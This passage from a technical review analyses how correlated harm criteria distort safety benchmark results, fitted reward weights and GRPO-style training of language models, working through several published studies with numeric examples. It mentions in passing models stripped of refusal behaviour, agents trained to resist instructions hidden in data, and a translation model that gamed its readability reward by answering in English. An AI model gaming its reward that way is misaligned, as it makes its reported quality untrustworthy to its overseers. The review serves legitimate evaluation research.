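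They also applied Campbell and Fiske's comparison, with harm categories as the traits and benchmarks as the methods. These are some of the average rank correlations:

| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
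| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Within a benchmark, models' scores on different harms correlate strongly, as they did for Zhang and colleagues. The average correlation across all ten categories is about 0.77, and ten categories that all correlated at that level would have an effective number of dimensions of 1.6. But three of the 13 models had been modified to remove their refusal behavior, which raises scores on every harm together and so strengthens the correlations. A shared scorer may have raised them further.

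A model's score on one privacy benchmark is a poor guide to its score on another. The benchmarks probably define privacy differently, so the low correlation may not be due to poor measurement. Zhang and colleagues found that requests for personal information were the safest of their 18 categories, with 98% of responses safe, but privacy and impersonation together were a notable weakness in the test of 20 models.

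The judge is a smaller source of error in Zhang and colleagues' safe/unsafe labels. Two of the researchers checked 300 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% and 97% of them, and two other model judges also agreed well with it. But GPT-5.2 scored every category, and these checks don't show how much the correlations between categories would change if each category had a different judge.

### Model families and repeated configurations

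Statistical tests usually assume that cases are independent, but AI models from one developer often share training data, methods and safety rules. The 61 configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested come from only 16 base models in five families. Google's Gemini accounts for 24 configurations and xAI's Grok for 16. Changing the word-choice settings made little difference to θ, so four configurations of one model are more like repeated measurements of that model than four separate models.

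A single unusually unsafe model family can also create a common dimension. The eight Grok configurations without step-by-step reasoning gave unsafe responses to 35% of the English requests. Suppose eight configurations are two standard deviations less safe than the other 53 in every harm category, but the categories are unrelated within each group. Each pair of categories then correlates at 0.31 across all 61 configurations, which is higher than the 0.26 in the earlier example with an eigenvalue ratio of 7.4. The correlation is real, but it reflects one family's general weakness and may not hold among other developers' models.

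Zhang and colleagues refitted their item response model using only one configuration of each base model, and the models' ranking barely changed. However, a stable ranking doesn't show that there is only one dimension, and the paper reports the eigenvalue ratio only for the full set of configurations.

The 192 models in the Fonseca Rivera study come from 36 developers, which is a considerable advantage. But they include 36 of Alibaba's Qwen models and several near-duplicates, such as GPT-4o mini under both a general and a dated name. Because so many models are related, 134 rows contain less information than 134 independent ones would. Parallel analysis assumes independent rows, so it may keep too many factors.

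The correlation between two safety tests can depend heavily on which models are included. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a test of recognizing harmless behavior in records of AI agents with a test of not carrying out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18 models. Leaving out each developer's models in turn gave correlations from −0.22 to 0.39 for the larger set. Parallel analysis of the 18 models' scores kept no factors.

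A good check is to repeat the factor analysis, leaving out one developer's models each time. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) does this for 17 developer families and compares the resulting factors. Neither of the two main studies reports such a check for its dimensions. Desai and colleagues instead resampled whole families to estimate the uncertainty of their correlations, which avoids treating related models as independent.

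General ability may also cause safety scores to correlate. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with tests of capability than with other benchmarks of the same concept. If a bias test includes a question about who is strong, and the passage doesn't say, a model may answer wrongly because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Similarly, the truthfulness factor may partly measure how much a model knows.

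### Shared refusal and human judgments of harm

Even if refusal varied along exactly one dimension across models, people could still distinguish many harms. A developer may regard burglary and self-harm as completely different problems and still train a model to refuse requests about both. If some developers put more effort into refusal than others, their models will be safer on both topics, and the two safety scores will correlate.

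Suppose people label whether each request in a set involves burglary and whether it involves self-harm, and the two labels are uncorrelated. Three models refuse 99%, 90% and 70% of the burglary requests, and the same percentages of the self-harm requests. The effective number of dimensions is 2 for the people's labels but 1 for the models' refusal rates, because the rates measure how consistently each model refuses rather than what people think is in each request.

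Scoring responses only as safe or unsafe also hides how the style of refusal varies with the type of harm. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 23% of refusals involving sex-related crimes expressed empathy or solidarity, compared with 8% of those involving hate.

Similar differences exist inside the models. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found distinct internal patterns for different types of refusal, but strengthening any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a simple statistical model that used the same internal state that predicts refusal to identify ten harm categories. Given one request from a category and one from outside it, the statistical model ranked them correctly 89% to 97% of the time. Some of this information probably comes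 directly from the requests' wording, since it was already available at the first stage of processing. Still, a language model can contain information about many kinds of harm and refuse them all in the same way.

Safety test results can also contain more dimensions than human judgments do. For example, people might consider insults and discrimination nearly the same harm. If some developers train against only one of them, models' scores on the two will vary separately, and a factor analysis across models would find two dimensions where human ratings have one.

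## What correlated criteria do to fitted weights

A developer with separate scores for privacy violation, insult and other criteria must decide how much each should count. Many developers choose the weights that best reproduce people's overall judgments, assuming those weights reflect what people care about. But when criteria are correlated, very different weights can reproduce the same judgments almost equally well.

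### Inferring weights from overall judgments

Suppose annotators give each response an overall harm rating as well as a score on each of k criteria. Linear regression finds the weights w that make the squared errors in this equation as small as possible:

overall rating = w₀ + w₁ × (score 1) + … + wₖ × (score k) + error.

For pairwise preferences, the Bradley–Terry model uses the same weighted sum as the reward:

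P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(w₁d₁ + … + wₖdₖ).

Here d₁ is A's score on the first criterion minus B's, and σ is the logistic function. Suppose higher scores mean greater safety, and the weights are 0.5 for privacy and 0.3 for insult. If A scores two points higher than B on privacy and one point lower on insult, the weighted sum is 0.7 and A has a 67% chance of winning.

Correlated criteria cause the same trouble in both forms, but the pairwise form depends on the correlation between score differences, which can be weaker than the correlation between the scores. For example, a request about hacking raises the privacy and cybercrime scores of most responses to it, but two responses to the same request share that increase, so it cancels out in the differences.

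### The variance inflation factor

The variance of a fitted weight measures how much it would change from one sample of ratings to another. Suppose two criteria, each scaled to have a variance of 1, have a correlation of r:

- The second criterion predicts a share r² of the variance in the first, which leaves 1 − r².
- Only this remaining variation helps to estimate the first criterion's weight. When both scores rise together, either could be the reason for a higher overall rating.
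- With n responses and an error variance of s², the variance of the weight is s² / [n(1 − r²)].
- If the criteria were uncorrelated, it would be s² / n.

Dividing the third result by the fourth gives the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − r²).

| Correlation | VIF | Increase in the width of a confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.4 | 1.2 times |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 times |
| 0.93 | 7.4 | 2.7 times |

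The labels for economic crime and white-collar crime in PKU-SafeRLHF correlate at 0.55, so their overlap would reduce the precision of fitted weights only slightly. In the study of "factor collapse", most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93. At a correlation of 0.93, a team would need 7.4 times as many ratings to estimate a weight as precisely as it could with uncorrelated criteria.

With more than two criteria, r² becomes R², the share of a criterion's variance that all the others predict together. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this general form and cites a common rule of thumb that a VIF above 10 indicates severe collinearity. Collinearity can be hard to see in a table of pairwise correlations. If one criterion is the average of ten uncorrelated ones, its correlation with each is only 0.32, but its VIF is infinite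 because the ten together predict it perfectly.

### A precise sum and an uncertain difference

Collinearity makes it hard to divide the weight between two criteria, but it doesn't make their combined weight hard to estimate. If the criteria have correlation r, the variance of the sum of their estimated weights is proportional to 1/(1 + r), and the variance of the difference is proportional to 1/(1 − r). At r = 0.9, the variance of the difference is 19 times the variance of the sum.

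Suppose people give privacy violation and cybercrime equal weights of 0.4, the two scores correlate at 0.9, and a team has 200 rated responses. If all scores and ratings have a variance of 1, typical 95% confidence intervals would be:

| Quantity | True value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy weight | 0.4 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| Sum of the weights | 0.8 | 0.71 to 0.89 |
| Difference between the weights | 0 | −0.39 to 0.39 |

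The team can be confident that the two harms together matter a lot, but one could easily seem to have three times the weight of the other.

For many purposes this is harmless. As long as new responses resemble the old ones, weights of 0.8 and 0 give predictions that correlate at 0.97 with those from the true weights. But the two sets of weights give different predictions for a response that gives out someone's home address without helping anyone commit a crime. Developers would want to know what people think in cases like this.

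### When random error moves weight to the wrong criterion

Collecting more ratings shrinks these intervals, but the weights can still be wrong if the criteria differ in reliability. Suppose people's overall ratings depend only on privacy violation, with a weight of 1. The true levels of privacy violation and cybercrime correlate at 0.9. Annotators score cybercrime without error, but their privacy scores have a reliability of 0.7.

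If the true levels have a variance of 1, the privacy scores have a variance of 1/0.7, or 1.43. The least-squares weights solve two equations:

1.43 × (privacy weight) + 0.9 × (cybercrime weight) = 1

0.9 × (privacy weight) + 1 × (cybercrime weight) = 0.9

The fitted weights are 0.31 for privacy and 0.62 for cybercrime, so cybercrime, which people ignore, gets twice the weight of privacy, which they care about.

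This happens because the cybercrime score measures privacy violation better than the noisy privacy score does. It has a correlation of 0.9 with the true level of privacy violation, compared with 0.84 (the square root of 0.7) for the privacy score. Relying on the cybercrime score improves prediction. The fitted model explains 87% of the variance in overall ratings, compared with 70% for privacy scores alone.

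More data makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it. The true cybercrime weight is 0, but the 95% interval for the fitted weight is about 0.59 to 0.66 with 1,000 responses and 0.62 to 0.63 with 100,000.

A team that knows the reliability can correct for it by subtracting the error variance, 0.43, from 1.43 in the first equation, which gives weights of 1 and 0. But the correction is sensitive to the reliability estimate. If the team mistakenly believes the reliability is 0.8, it gets 0.57 and 0.39. The correction also assumes that the error in the privacy scores is unrelated to everything else, which halo would violate.

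Harm criteria probably differ in reliability. Raters can more easily tell whether a response contains a phone number than whether it is manipulative. The ranking of harms by fitted weight may therefore partly reflect how easy each harm is to score.

### Omitted criteria and reversed signs

When a regression leaves out something people care about, the criteria that correlate with it pick up some of its weight. Suppose insult and discrimination each have a true weight of 0.5 and correlate at 0.9. If a team records only insult, its fitted weight will be 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. More data doesn't remove this bias. No list of criteria covers everything annotators react to, so some bias of this kind is likely in any real fit.

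Adding the missing criterion can cause a different surprise. Suppose overall harm ratings correlate at 0.6 with insult and 0.7 with discrimination, and the two criteria again correlate at 0.9. The fitted weights are

insult: (0.6 − 0.9 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.81) = −0.16

discrimination: (0.7 − 0.9 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.84.

More insulting responses get higher harm ratings, but insult has a negative weight. The gap between the weights of insult and the other criterion equals the gap between their correlations with the overall rating, divided by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two criteria. Here r is 0.9, so a gap of 0.1 between the correlations becomes a gap of 1 between the weights. If insult's correlation with the overall rating were 0.65 instead of 0.6, its weight would be +0.11. With 200 responses, random sampling could easily change the correlation by that much.

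Sign reversals can also persist in large samples. Sharma and colleagues predicted the temperature at which materials become superconducting from 81 features. With samples of 810 materials, predictions were good, but the uncertainty in many weights was as large as the weights. With 16,200, the uncertainty was much smaller, but closely related features still had weights with opposite signs. For example, the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass had opposite signs, even though both correlated with the temperature in the same direction.

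Even a stable negative weight on insult wouldn't justify rewarding a model for insults. The weight might reflect an omitted criterion or unreliable scores, so, as with psychological harm in PluriHarms, it doesn't show that people think insults make a response safer.

Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025), in *REMOR*, met negative weights when training a model to write peer reviews of scientific papers. They scored reviews on nine aspects, including criticism, examples and suggestions, and fitted weights to people's choices between pairs of reviews. These are four of the nine weights from two fitting methods:

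| Aspect | Bradley–Terry regression | Constrained optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | −0.20 | 0.79 |
| Examples | −0.74 | 0.38 |
| Presentation and reporting | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Suggestions and solutions | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Six of the nine weights changed sign between the two methods. Collinearity could have caused this, but the paper doesn't report the correlations between aspects, and nine weights fitted to only 130 samples would be unstable anyway.

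Because negative weights seemed senseless, Taechoyotin and Acuna then required every weight to be positive or zero, which assumes that more of an aspect never makes a review worse. In the version they chose, six aspects got a weight of zero before a small adjustment, and 96% of the final weight went to the overlap in wording between the review and the paper. The overlap score averaged only about 0.03 for human reviews, while most other aspects averaged over 0.1, so part of its weight compensates for its smaller scale.

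The researchers conclude that people don't favor criticism in reviews, but a weight that moves from −0.20 to 0.79 to 0 can't support that conclusion. The fitted weights also worked poorly for training. The model trained on them wrote long, repetitive reviews, and the researchers preferred the reviews from a model trained with equal weights.

### Variation that several criteria can explain

Even precise weights with sensible signs can give a misleading picture of how much each criterion contributes. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, had about 200 people score 37,120 chatbot responses from 0 to 4 on overall helpfulness and four other criteria. They then regressed helpfulness on the other four:

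| Criterion | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 |
| Coherence | 0.63 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 |
| Complexity | 0.24 |

Together the four criteria explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, and each contribution was statistically significant. But correctness alone explained 72.7% (the square of its correlation with helpfulness), so the other three added only about 0.3 percentage points. With 37,120 responses, a criterion needs to add only about 0.003 percentage points to be statistically significant.

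Coherence would explain 40% of the variance by itself, so nearly all of what it predicts must overlap with correctness. This would require the two criteria to correlate at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. They may correlate because incoherent answers are usually wrong too, or because annotators scored all the criteria together and their impression of one affected their scores on the others (a halo effect). The definition of correctness is also close to that of helpfulness, since a correct response had to cover everything in the instruction.

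A criterion that adds almost nothing to a regression can still be useful in training. Wang and colleagues trained a model to produce responses with requested scores on each criterion, and it scored 7.54 out of 10 on a test of helpfulness. The score fell to 7.13 when they left coherence out of training and to 7.07 when they left out verbosity. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

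The same overlap makes it hard to tell whether clinicians choose AI answers for their safety or for their presentation. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analyzed 5,168 comparisons in which a clinician chose the better of two answers to a medical question and scored both on several criteria. They fitted Bradley–Terry regressions to the choices and measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that predicts no better than chance and 1 for a model that predicts perfectly.

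| Criteria in the regression | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusal and escalation | 0.0002 |
| All seven | 0.731 |

Elhassan and colleagues divide each group's separate pseudo-R² by the sum of the two and report that surface features account for 51.6% of explained preference and safety for 48.3%. But that sum is 1.14, while the full model reaches only 0.731. Adding the safety scores to the surface features raises the fit by about 0.14, and adding the surface features to the safety scores raises it by 0.18. Either group could explain the remaining 0.41, so more than half of the explained preference can't be assigned to one or the other. This split is approximate because pseudo-R² doesn't divide as neatly as variance does. Completeness is also partly a matter of safety, since an answer that omits a warning about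 a drug is both incomplete and dangerous.

The other main result is that in 39.0% to 46.0% of votes, depending on the safety criterion, the clinician had scored the chosen answer no higher than the rejected one on that criterion, so the vote carried no positive signal about safety. For 19.8% of votes, this was true of every available safety criterion.

Most of these cases were ties. On harmlessness, the chosen answer scored lower than the other in 4.0% of votes, the same in 42.0% and higher in 54.0%. When the scores differed, clinicians chose the less harmful answer 93% of the time. This is much better agreement than the paper's title suggests, although clinicians may have adjusted their scores to match their choice. A tie makes the score difference 0, so it gives a regression no direct information about the weight of harmlessness. About two-fifths of the sample is therefore of little use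 for estimating that weight.

### Ridge penalties and grouped weights

The most common statistical remedy for collinearity is ridge regression, which adds a penalty to the squared error in order to discourage large weights. The penalty is α times the sum of the squared weights, so α sets its strength. Applied to the insult example, it gives:

| α | Insult weight | Discrimination weight | Correlation of predictions with ratings |
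|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.16 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

The ridge penalty removes the negative sign and brings the two weights closer together. Sharma and colleagues show that it also limits the variance inflation factor (VIF) to at most 1/(4α), so an α of 0.025 keeps every VIF at or below 10. In small samples, ridge regression often improves prediction because the weights no longer follow random quirks of the data.

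But ridge regression builds in the assumption that very unequal weights on similar criteria are unlikely, and α sets how strongly that assumption counts, so the fitted weights don't show how people weigh insult against discrimination. Discrimination has about seven times the weight of insult at α = 0.1 but about twice the weight at α = 0.5, where the predictions are nearly as good. Sharma and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their physics data and see no principled way to choose one α for interpreting the weights.

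Ridge regression doesn't remove the bias that random error causes either. In the example where people care only about privacy, scaling both scores to a variance of 1 gives weights of 0.37 for privacy and 0.62 for cybercrime. A ridge penalty of 0.1 changes them to 0.38 and 0.56.

Grouping correlated criteria helps because the sum of their weights is easier to estimate than the difference. A team can average the scores for insult and discrimination into one "abuse" score, average privacy violation and cybercrime into an "intrusion" score, and fit one weight to each. These weights are stable and have a clear meaning if the groups are only weakly correlated with each other. The method assumes that the criteria within a group deserve equal weight, so it can't reveal whether people care about only one of them. It also fails if the groups overlap, as safety and presentation do in the clinical data.

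### Reward models with other ways of setting weights

Several teams have built reward models that score many criteria separately and combine the scores without an ordinary regression. They tested them on RewardBench, which checks how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses:

| Method | Accuracy on safety pairs | Alternative | Accuracy of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 92.2% | Single-score model that it was built on | 87.8% |
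| Rule selection | 95.1% | Average of all 100 rules | 93.9% |
| ENCORE | 88.5% | Equal weights for ten rules | 85.5% |

All three methods beat the alternative in their row, which is evidence that they predict better. Comparing rows would be misleading because the models and training data differ. The benchmark also does not test whether the weights match people's priorities.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, which scores a response on 19 criteria. A small neural network chooses the weights for these criteria based on the user's request, so safety can count for more in a question about weapons than in one about algebra. Most of the criteria correlated strongly with verbosity, and the weights can't be negative, so any combination of the criteria would have favored long answers.

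To prevent this, Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from every other criterion, choosing each multiple so that the adjusted criterion is uncorrelated with verbosity in one reference dataset. This treats the whole connection between length and quality as bias, so an answer that is longer because it covers more of the question loses part of the credit for that coverage. The same objection applies to statistical corrections for halo.

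The adjustment also leaves much of the overlap among the other criteria in place. If two criteria each correlate at 0.5 with verbosity and at 0.6 with each other, they still correlate at 0.47 afterward. The main results don't test the adjustment separately, so the gain in accuracy could come from the changing weights or the 19 criteria instead. A developer can see which criteria drove a score, but the weight on "helpfulness" applies to helpfulness after its correlation with verbosity is removed.

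Another approach is to pick criteria that overlap less. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules. They converted each rule's text to a vector and used an algorithm to pick the 100 rules whose vectors were most nearly orthogonal, so that the rules overlapped as little as possible. For each pair of responses, they looked for the five rules on which the two scores differed most, with some preference for rules relevant to the request. They labeled the response with the higher average score on those five rules as the preferred one in the training data.

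This method relies on differently worded rules measuring different things, but a judge with a strong halo effect may give nearly the same scores on all 100. If one response is full of abuse, rules about insults, harassment, respect and inclusion could all show large gaps and fill most of the five places with a single judgment. Choosing the largest gaps also favors rules with noisy scores. The five rules count equally, so there are no fitted weights to interpret, but the list of chosen rules helps explain each decision.

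The improvement over using all 100 rules was small, about nine more correct pairs out of 740. The model got 13 more pairs right on questions an AI shouldn't answer and 6 fewer on harmless requests that contain alarming words, so some of the gain may come from a stronger preference for refusals.

ENCORE gives less weight to rules whose scores are more evenly spread. In *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B score about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules. They measured the spread of each rule's scores with Shannon entropy, which is highest when every score is equally common. Rules with higher entropy agreed less often with people's preferences (a correlation of −0.93 across the ten rules). ENCORE therefore makes each rule's weight proportional to exp(−entropy/2), so a rule with an entropy of 1 gets 1.65 times the weight of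 a rule with an entropy of 2.

The pattern held in several tests with different data and a different judge, but it isn't guaranteed to hold elsewhere. A rule that gives every response the same score has an entropy of 0 and gets the highest weight, even though it can't distinguish any two responses. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, but a rule for a harm that rarely occurs in the data comes close. A rule that agreed perfectly with human judgment would get the lowest weight if its scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

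They also offer a theorem that high-entropy rules get weights near zero in a Bradley–Terry fit. The theorem treats such rules as equivalent to random guessing, but the last example shows that they aren't always. Correlations between rules also cause a problem. Suppose one rule has a correlation of 0.6 with preferences, another has none, and the two rules have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Linear regression then gives them weights of 0.8 and −0.4. The second rule is useless by itself but improves the prediction by canceling error in the first.

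ENCORE does not account for correlations between rules, so two copies of one rule would each get full weight, and a summed reward would count the same harm twice. Its weights are easy to calculate and inspect, but they measure how spread out a judge's scores are, not how much people care about each harm.

### Responses that separate the criteria

Responses written to vary each harm separately help to explain why two labels correlate. Overall ratings of these responses would also give direct evidence of how people weigh the two harms, which collinearity leaves uncertain. The responses may be less natural than ordinary chatbot output, and people may not weigh harms the same way in every context.

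Removing the correlation from only half the responses helps a lot. Suppose privacy violation and cybercrime scores correlate at 0.9 in one half, and a team writes the other half so that the two scores have the same averages and variances but don't correlate. The correlation in the combined data is 0.45, and the variance inflation factor falls from 5.3 to 1.3. In the example where people care only about privacy but its scores are noisy, cybercrime's weight falls from 0.62 to 0.16, and privacy's rises from 0.31 to 0.65. Scoring privacy twice and averaging the results would bring the weights closer still to their true values of 0 for cybercrime and 1 for privacy.

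## Training on several criteria at once

When developers train a language model on several scores, they usually multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Correlated criteria then get more influence than their weights suggest, even when all the weights are equal.

### Double counting

Suppose the reward is the sum of one helpfulness score and four safety scores, for privacy, cybercrime, insult and discrimination, with higher scores for safer responses. Every score has a variance of 1, and helpfulness is uncorrelated with the rest. If each pair of safety scores correlates at r, their sum has a variance of 4 + 12r (four variances and 12 covariances). The standard deviation of that sum is 2 if the safety scores are independent and 3.8 if they correlate at 0.9, compared with 1 for helpfulness, even though all five scores have equal weight in both cases.

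The more a part of the reward varies between responses, the more it influences which response wins. Suppose a developer generates 16 responses to a request and keeps the one with the highest total reward. If the scores are normally distributed, the winner's helpfulness will average 0.79 standard deviations above the mean when the safety scores are independent, but only 0.44 when they correlate at 0.9.

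Whether it is a mistake to add up correlated safety scores depends on why they correlate. A response that exposes private data and also helps someone commit a crime does two kinds of harm, so it is reasonable to penalize it twice. But if the definitions of the harms overlap, the developer penalizes one harm twice. A halo effect, in which the judge's overall impression of a response influences every score, has a similar result. Suppose half the variance in each of four safety scores comes from that impression and half is specific to the harm. The impression then accounts for 80% of the variance in the sum, because it is common to all four scores while the specific parts partly cancel.

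Averaging the four safety scores doesn't solve the problem, because the spread of the average depends on how strongly the scores correlate. It is 0.96, close to the spread of helpfulness, if the scores correlate at 0.9, but only 0.5, half the spread of helpfulness, if they are independent. A developer who wants safety and helpfulness to have equal spread needs to measure the spread of the combined safety score and rescale that score to match.

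### How correlated rewards affect GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train language models on rewards. It works in four steps:

- The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt.
- Each response gets a total reward, the sum of its scores.
- The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's "advantage".
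- Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly each reward correlates with the advantage when the group is very large:

correlation of reward i with the advantage = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ).

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, Xᵢ is the sum of its covariances with the other rewards, and σ is the standard deviation of the total. A reward can therefore gain influence by varying more or by rising and falling with other rewards. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the reward that varies less has little effect on training. In the example with five scores, if the safety scores correlate with one another at 0.9, the correlation with the advantage is 0.25 for helpfulness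 and 0.93 for each safety score.

MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before adding them up. The two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 then both correlate with the advantage at 0.71. In general, the correlation becomes

(1 + Zᵢ) / √(K + Y),

where K is the number of rewards, Zᵢ is the sum of reward i's correlations with the others, and Y is the total of all the Zs. The paper's abstract promises that all rewards contribute evenly, but the formula guarantees this only if every reward has the same Z, as when none of them correlate. In the example with five scores, the variances are already equal, so MO-GRPO changes nothing. Helpfulness still correlates with the advantage at 0.25 and each safety score at 0.93.

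The method does correct differences in scale. Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GPT-4o-mini then compared the translations with those of the original model:

| Model | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| After GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 36% |
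| After MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 69% |

In one example, the model trained with GRPO avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, which earned a readability score of 0.99. The experiment doesn't test what happens when several criteria overlap, because with only two rewards, MO-GRPO gives both the same influence whatever their correlation.

Giving every criterion the same spread can also amplify noise. If a prompt asks for a lasagne recipe, the privacy scores of the responses may differ only because the judge makes small random errors. MO-GRPO rescales those errors until they vary as much as the helpfulness scores do.

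### CorrGRPO and whitening

GRPO's divisor is the square root of the sum of all the rewards' variances and covariances. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) replaces these with correlations, so that a reward with a large scale no longer dominates the divisor. It leaves the sum of rewards unchanged.

All responses to a prompt have the same divisor, so changing it scales their advantages by the same factor. As Hu and colleagues point out, this doesn't change the direction in which each prompt pushes the model. CorrGRPO therefore can't correct double counting among the responses to a prompt. When all the scores have a variance of 1, as in the earlier example, its advantages are identical to GRPO's.

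CorrGRPO changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose two uncorrelated rewards each have a standard deviation of 3 among responses to a hacking request, but only 0.03 among responses to a request for a lasagne recipe. GRPO rescales the advantages for both prompts to the same size, so trivial differences between recipes count as much as serious differences between answers about hacking. With CorrGRPO, the advantages for the hacking request are 100 times larger than those for the recipe request.

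CorrGRPO seems to help in practice. Hu and colleagues trained AI agents on the sum of two rewards, one for completing the user's task and one for resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data the agent reads. On one benchmark, a score combining both abilities was 42.0% for the original Qwen2.5-7B, 31.4% after GRPO and 47.9% after CorrGRPO. For Qwen3-8B, CorrGRPO scored 58.6% and GRPO 57.4% on the same benchmark, but on another CorrGRPO scored slightly lower, at 79.6% against 80.3%.

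They also trained models to write code with seven rewards, several of which overlap by design. A program must have valid syntax before it can compile, compile before it can run, and run before it can pass the tests. The largest model solved 24.1% of 228 test problems after CorrGRPO and 15.8% after GRPO. The main experiments don't include a version that divides by a constant, which would also give more weight to prompts whose responses differ a lot. Some of the improvement may therefore be unrelated to correlations.

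Hu and colleagues also describe RDPO, a method that does change the relative influence of correlated rewards. One of its steps is whitening, which transforms the scores so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Applied to the five scores, the options give safety the following spread relative to helpfulness:

| How the developer combines the scores | Independent safety scores | Safety scores that correlate at 0.9 |
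|---|---|---|
| Adds them up, with GRPO, MO-GRPO or CorrGRPO | 2 | 3.8 |
| Whitens them and adds them up | 2 | 2 |
| Averages the four safety scores, then adds helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Rescales the safety total to a spread of 1, then adds helpfulness | 1 | 1 |

Whitening removes the extra influence that comes from correlation, but it treats four near-copies of one safety score like four independent scores. Together they still have twice the spread of helpfulness, whereas a single copy would have the same spread as helpfulness. With the last option, the developer must decide which criteria belong together, as when grouping criteria to fit weights.

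### Principal components of preferences

A developer can look for dimensions in people's preferences instead of choosing criteria in advance. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 550,000 pairs of responses, each with one response marked as preferred by a person or a model. They ran each response through a language model, took the list of numbers the model used to represent it, and subtracted the rejected response's numbers from the preferred one's. A principal component analysis of these differences gave 2,048 components for the smallest model they used. Each component can serve as a separate reward model.

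The first component was the most accurate overall. With the smallest model, it picked the better response in 73.5% of pairs on RewardBench, about the same as an ordinary reward model trained on the same data (73.3%). Other components did better on particular qualities, including one that was right in 96% of pairs about humor, compared with 69% for the ordinary reward model. The researchers picked the best of 100 components for each quality after seeing the test results, but luck can't explain the 96%, because with roughly 80 pairs, the best of 100 components guessing at random would get only about 64% right.

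Safety didn't get its own component in the same way. With the smallest model, the first component and one other tied for best at identifying the safer response, though both did slightly worse than the ordinary reward model. With a larger model, the first component alone was best. In these data, the safer response therefore tends to be the one that people and models prefer overall, which makes safety hard to separate from overall preference.

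The number of components is weak evidence of how many things people care about. The method makes the components uncorrelated with each other for any data, and it finds the main ways in which preferred and rejected texts differ, which may include length or style. Luo and colleagues found that performance leveled off at about 100 components, but this isn't a count of dimensions either. Fitting weights to 100 components using five examples of each quality raised average accuracy from 71% to 90%, while using 100 random combinations of the same internal numbers raised it to 85%. Most of the improvement therefore came from adjusting the weights rather than from the components themselves.

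The fitted weights for storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with those for humor and for linguistic creativity, so Luo and colleagues suggest that some of these qualities may be redundant.

### Interference between helpfulness and harmlessness

Training one reward model on several criteria can cause problems when the criteria conflict. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on a dataset with separate sections for helpfulness and harmlessness. A third of the models were trained on the helpfulness section, a third on the harmlessness section, and a third on both.

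The mixed models often do worse than the specialized ones, which suggests that the goals of helpfulness and harmlessness interfere with each other. On average, the mixed models got right only 57% of the helpfulness items that at least one specialized model got right. The corresponding figure for harmlessness was 62%.

But the specialized models were good at their own tasks for a simple reason. The results on XSTest, a set of dangerous requests and of harmless requests that look dangerous, show how often each kind of reward model preferred the right response:

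| Training data | Should refuse | Should answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

The harmlessness models almost always preferred the refusal, and the helpfulness models almost always preferred the answer. Neither kind distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones much better than chance, while the mixed models were right three-quarters of the time. Because the two kinds of specialized model nearly always made opposite choices, one of them was right about almost every request. The mixed models' failure to match that combined record is therefore weak evidence of interference.

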